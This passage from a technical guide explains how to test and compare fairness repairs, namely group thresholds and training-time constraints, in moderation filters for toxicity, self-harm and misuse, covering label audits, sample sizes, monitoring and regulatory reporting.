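Reviewers need to know the policy and the dialect or condition, but they shouldn't see the original label or the filter's score, because either could sway them. When harm is rare, a few mistakes by even careful reviewers can distort the result. In the example, five mistaken "harmful" labels in the lowest band would cut the estimated detection rate from 80% to 74%, so a second reviewer should check every post in that band that the first marks as harmful.

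The same problem arises at Pinterest, where a language model does most of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. The company therefore sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and retests the model on a "golden set" labelled by subject experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes this set as the company's benchmark for ground truth.

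The team can now measure the gap on both the recorded labels and the new ones. If the gap appears only on the recorded labels, as in Case 1 of the labelling example, the filter needs neither repair. If it appears only on the new labels, as in Case 2, the filter has probably learned the annotators' mistakes.

The new labels can also show what kind of mistakes the annotators made. Suppose they wrongly marked 5% of A's harmless posts and missed 20% of A's harmful ones, while for B the figures were 10% and 12%. They might have understood B's posts less well, or they might have been stricter with B. Bakalar and colleagues separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a model from psychology. It assumes that annotators form an impression of how harmful a post is and mark it if the impression exceeds a cut-off t. Impressions of harmless posts follow a bell curve, and impressions of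 harmful posts follow the same curve shifted by a distance d:

$$t=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{false positive rate}),\qquad d=t-\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmful posts missed}),$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. In the example, d is about 2.5 for both groups, so the annotators could tell harmful from harmless equally well. But t is 1.64 for A and 1.28 for B. If 10% of each group's posts are harmful, they marked A's posts once the chance of harm reached about 23%, and B's at about 11%. Clearer guidelines might fix that, whereas annotators who couldn't understand B's posts would need replacing.

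### The versions to compare

Only now should the team fit the repairs. It needs five versions of the filter:

| Version | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Standard training | Shows the gap before any repair |
| Standard training with group thresholds | Shows what the team can achieve without retraining |
| Training-time constraint | Shows what the team can achieve without group data at decision time |
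| Constraint with group thresholds added | Shows whether the constraint gave the model better scores |
| Standard training on relabelled data | Shows how much of the gap came from the training labels |

If the constrained model with thresholds does no better than the standard model with thresholds, the constraint hasn't improved the scores, and its only advantage is that the finished filter needs no group data. Recalibrating each group's scores is a poor substitute for thresholds here. In Roy and colleagues' tests on synthetic patient records, group thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, while recalibration narrowed it in only 19.

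All versions should start from the same base model and aim for the same permitted gap. They should also flag about the same number of texts overall, since a filter can shrink its gaps by flagging less. The team should split the relabelled texts into separate parts for training, for choosing the thresholds and the penalty weight, and for the final comparison. Both repairs should use the same new labels. If only the thresholds used them, the test would partly measure the benefit of better labels. All texts by the same person should go in the same part, because a filter trained or tuned on some of a person's posts may classify the rest more accurately.

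The team should train each model several times, because the gap can change with the random seed. If the gap's standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, five runs of each version give a margin of about 3 points on the difference between their averages. Eleven runs, the number Baldini and colleagues averaged when they varied the amount of training data, reduce the margin to 1.8 points. They dropped the few runs in which training failed altogether, but a team should count such failures because it may have to retrain its filter every few months.

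### Signs that a repair has failed

A gap between groups can close because the filter got worse for one of them, so the team should report both rates for every group before and after each repair. It should also report how many harmful texts each repaired version misses that the original filter caught.

New high-confidence errors, like those Surana found after reweighting and Group DRO, are easy to overlook because they barely affect the averages. Small samples can't rule them out. If none of 100 harmless posts scores above 0.99, the true share could still be 3%, and with 300 posts it could still be 1%. A team can find these errors more efficiently by sampling directly from the posts that each version would remove automatically.

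A result near the permitted gap isn't safe either. With 1,055 harmless texts per group and true rates of about 5%, the margin on the gap is 1.9 points. If the limit is 3 points, a measured gap of 0.5 is a clear pass, but a gap of 2 could really be 3.9. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), researchers ran the same models with different numerical settings and a limit of 5 points. Of the 17 verdicts with a margin of error that included the limit, 6 changed. None of the other 43 did. (Five of the six changes were in models for tabular data.)

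A team should assess small groups separately because their measured error rates are imprecise. *Same Model, Different People* reports error rates for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases, but with 30 harmful texts, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of 14 points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that one fixed limit doesn't reliably identify unfair treatment when groups differ in size. The team often can't tell whether the filter treats a very small group fairly, and it should collect more texts before calling the filter fair.

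Roy and colleagues warn that a test may find no disparity because there is none, because it examined the wrong things, or because the group was too small. One of their diagnostic tools missed all 48 planted problems when they gave it the wrong features to examine, and nothing in its output showed the failure. A team can check its test by planting a fault, such as adding 0.15 to all of B's scores, and seeing whether the test detects it.

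### Toxicity, self-harm and misuse

The design depends on the harm, mainly because the people at risk and the supply of harmful texts differ.

| | Toxicity | Self-harm | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Author groups or dialects for wrongful flags, mentioned groups for missed abuse | Author groups, such as language, age or condition | Language or dialect of the request |
| Main measure | Both error rates | Missed messages at a fixed number of alerts | Lowest detection rate in any language or dialect, then wrongful refusals |
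| Reviewers | Speakers of the dialect and members of the groups under attack | Clinicians and people who know how the group expresses distress | Experts on the harm, with native speakers |
| Harmful texts | Stratified sample of real posts | Stratified sample plus cases found in other ways | Matched prompts written for the test |

For self-harm, random sampling is impractical. If one message in 200 shows a real risk, the team would have to read about 218,000 messages per group to find 1,090 that do. It can add cases found without the filter, such as people whose friends reported them or volunteers whose questionnaire answers show a risk. These people may write more openly about their distress than others at risk, so the filter's detection rate is probably higher for them, and the team should report it separately. Reviewers may also find someone who is still in danger, so before they start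 reading, the service needs a plan for helping that person.

Real harmful requests are rare, and the people who send them try to hide them, so a team can have native speakers write the same harmful request in several dialects and compare the filter's decisions pair by pair. If the filter catches 80% of the standard versions and 75% of the dialect versions, and decides differently on 15% of the pairs, about 465 pairs are enough to show the difference. These prompts test how the filter responds to wording, but they don't show what share of real misuse it catches. An attacker can choose whichever dialect the filter handles worst, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average gap. The team should still measure false positive rates on real requests.

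### Monitoring after release

Thresholds and constraints both depend on the texts the team fitted them to. Surana's standard classifier, trained on news comments, had an AUC of 0.940 on similar comments but 0.564 on social media posts. A smaller drop could follow when a website adds a new feature or attracts users in another country, and the repair may stop working.

Given the sample sizes above, a team that labels 250 new harmless texts per group each month would probably notice within a month if B's false positive rate rose to 12% while A's stayed at 5%. A rise to 8% would take more than four months of pooled samples to detect. An increase in missed harm takes even longer to detect, so the team shouldn't rely on routine monitoring to catch it after a major change.

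The team should repeat the comparison and refit the thresholds before release whenever the policy, the model or the scale of its scores changes. Pinterest does a similar check when it updates the risk scores behind its sampling, running the old and new scores side by side to see whether the estimates agree. Its system alerts an employee if violations change by more than the smallest amount the company can reliably detect in a week, typically 5% to 6.5% of their usual level. Staff then rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the ones that influenced the estimate most, to see whether the labeller changed rather than the content.

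Alarms need testing on more than one dataset. Roy and colleagues tried a common type that adds up small deviations and goes off when the total crosses a limit. A limit that suited one synthetic group of patients caused false alarms or missed real shifts in others.

### What companies and regulators publish

Large platforms now publish some error rates because EU law requires it, but the figures are of little use for testing the two repairs. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's common format, for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a detection rate of 52%. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content and a detection rate of 0.15%. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while Snapchat,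 TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead.

The British regulator Ofcom has set out what it might ask of companies that want accreditation for tools to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse. Its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) makes the false positive rate a mandatory measure. To get full marks on its illustrative questions, a company would need labels checked by a diverse group of moderators and fairness audits after each retraining, with independent verification. The scheme doesn't cover toxicity or self-harm filters, but these questions would suit them too. Ofcom decided against mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the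 tech sector* reports that Ofcom also found many companies' risk assessments contain little about how they test their moderation.

Facebook's account comes closest to the test described here. Its researchers had experts judge some posts again and tested the annotators separately from the model, though they lacked the data to study some groups. They thought fairness constraints in training were often unwise, because a constraint can hide the cause of a gap, such as missing data or a badly chosen target, and leave people worse off. But they report no results comparing a constrained filter with one that uses group thresholds, so a team that wants to know which works better on its own texts has to test both.
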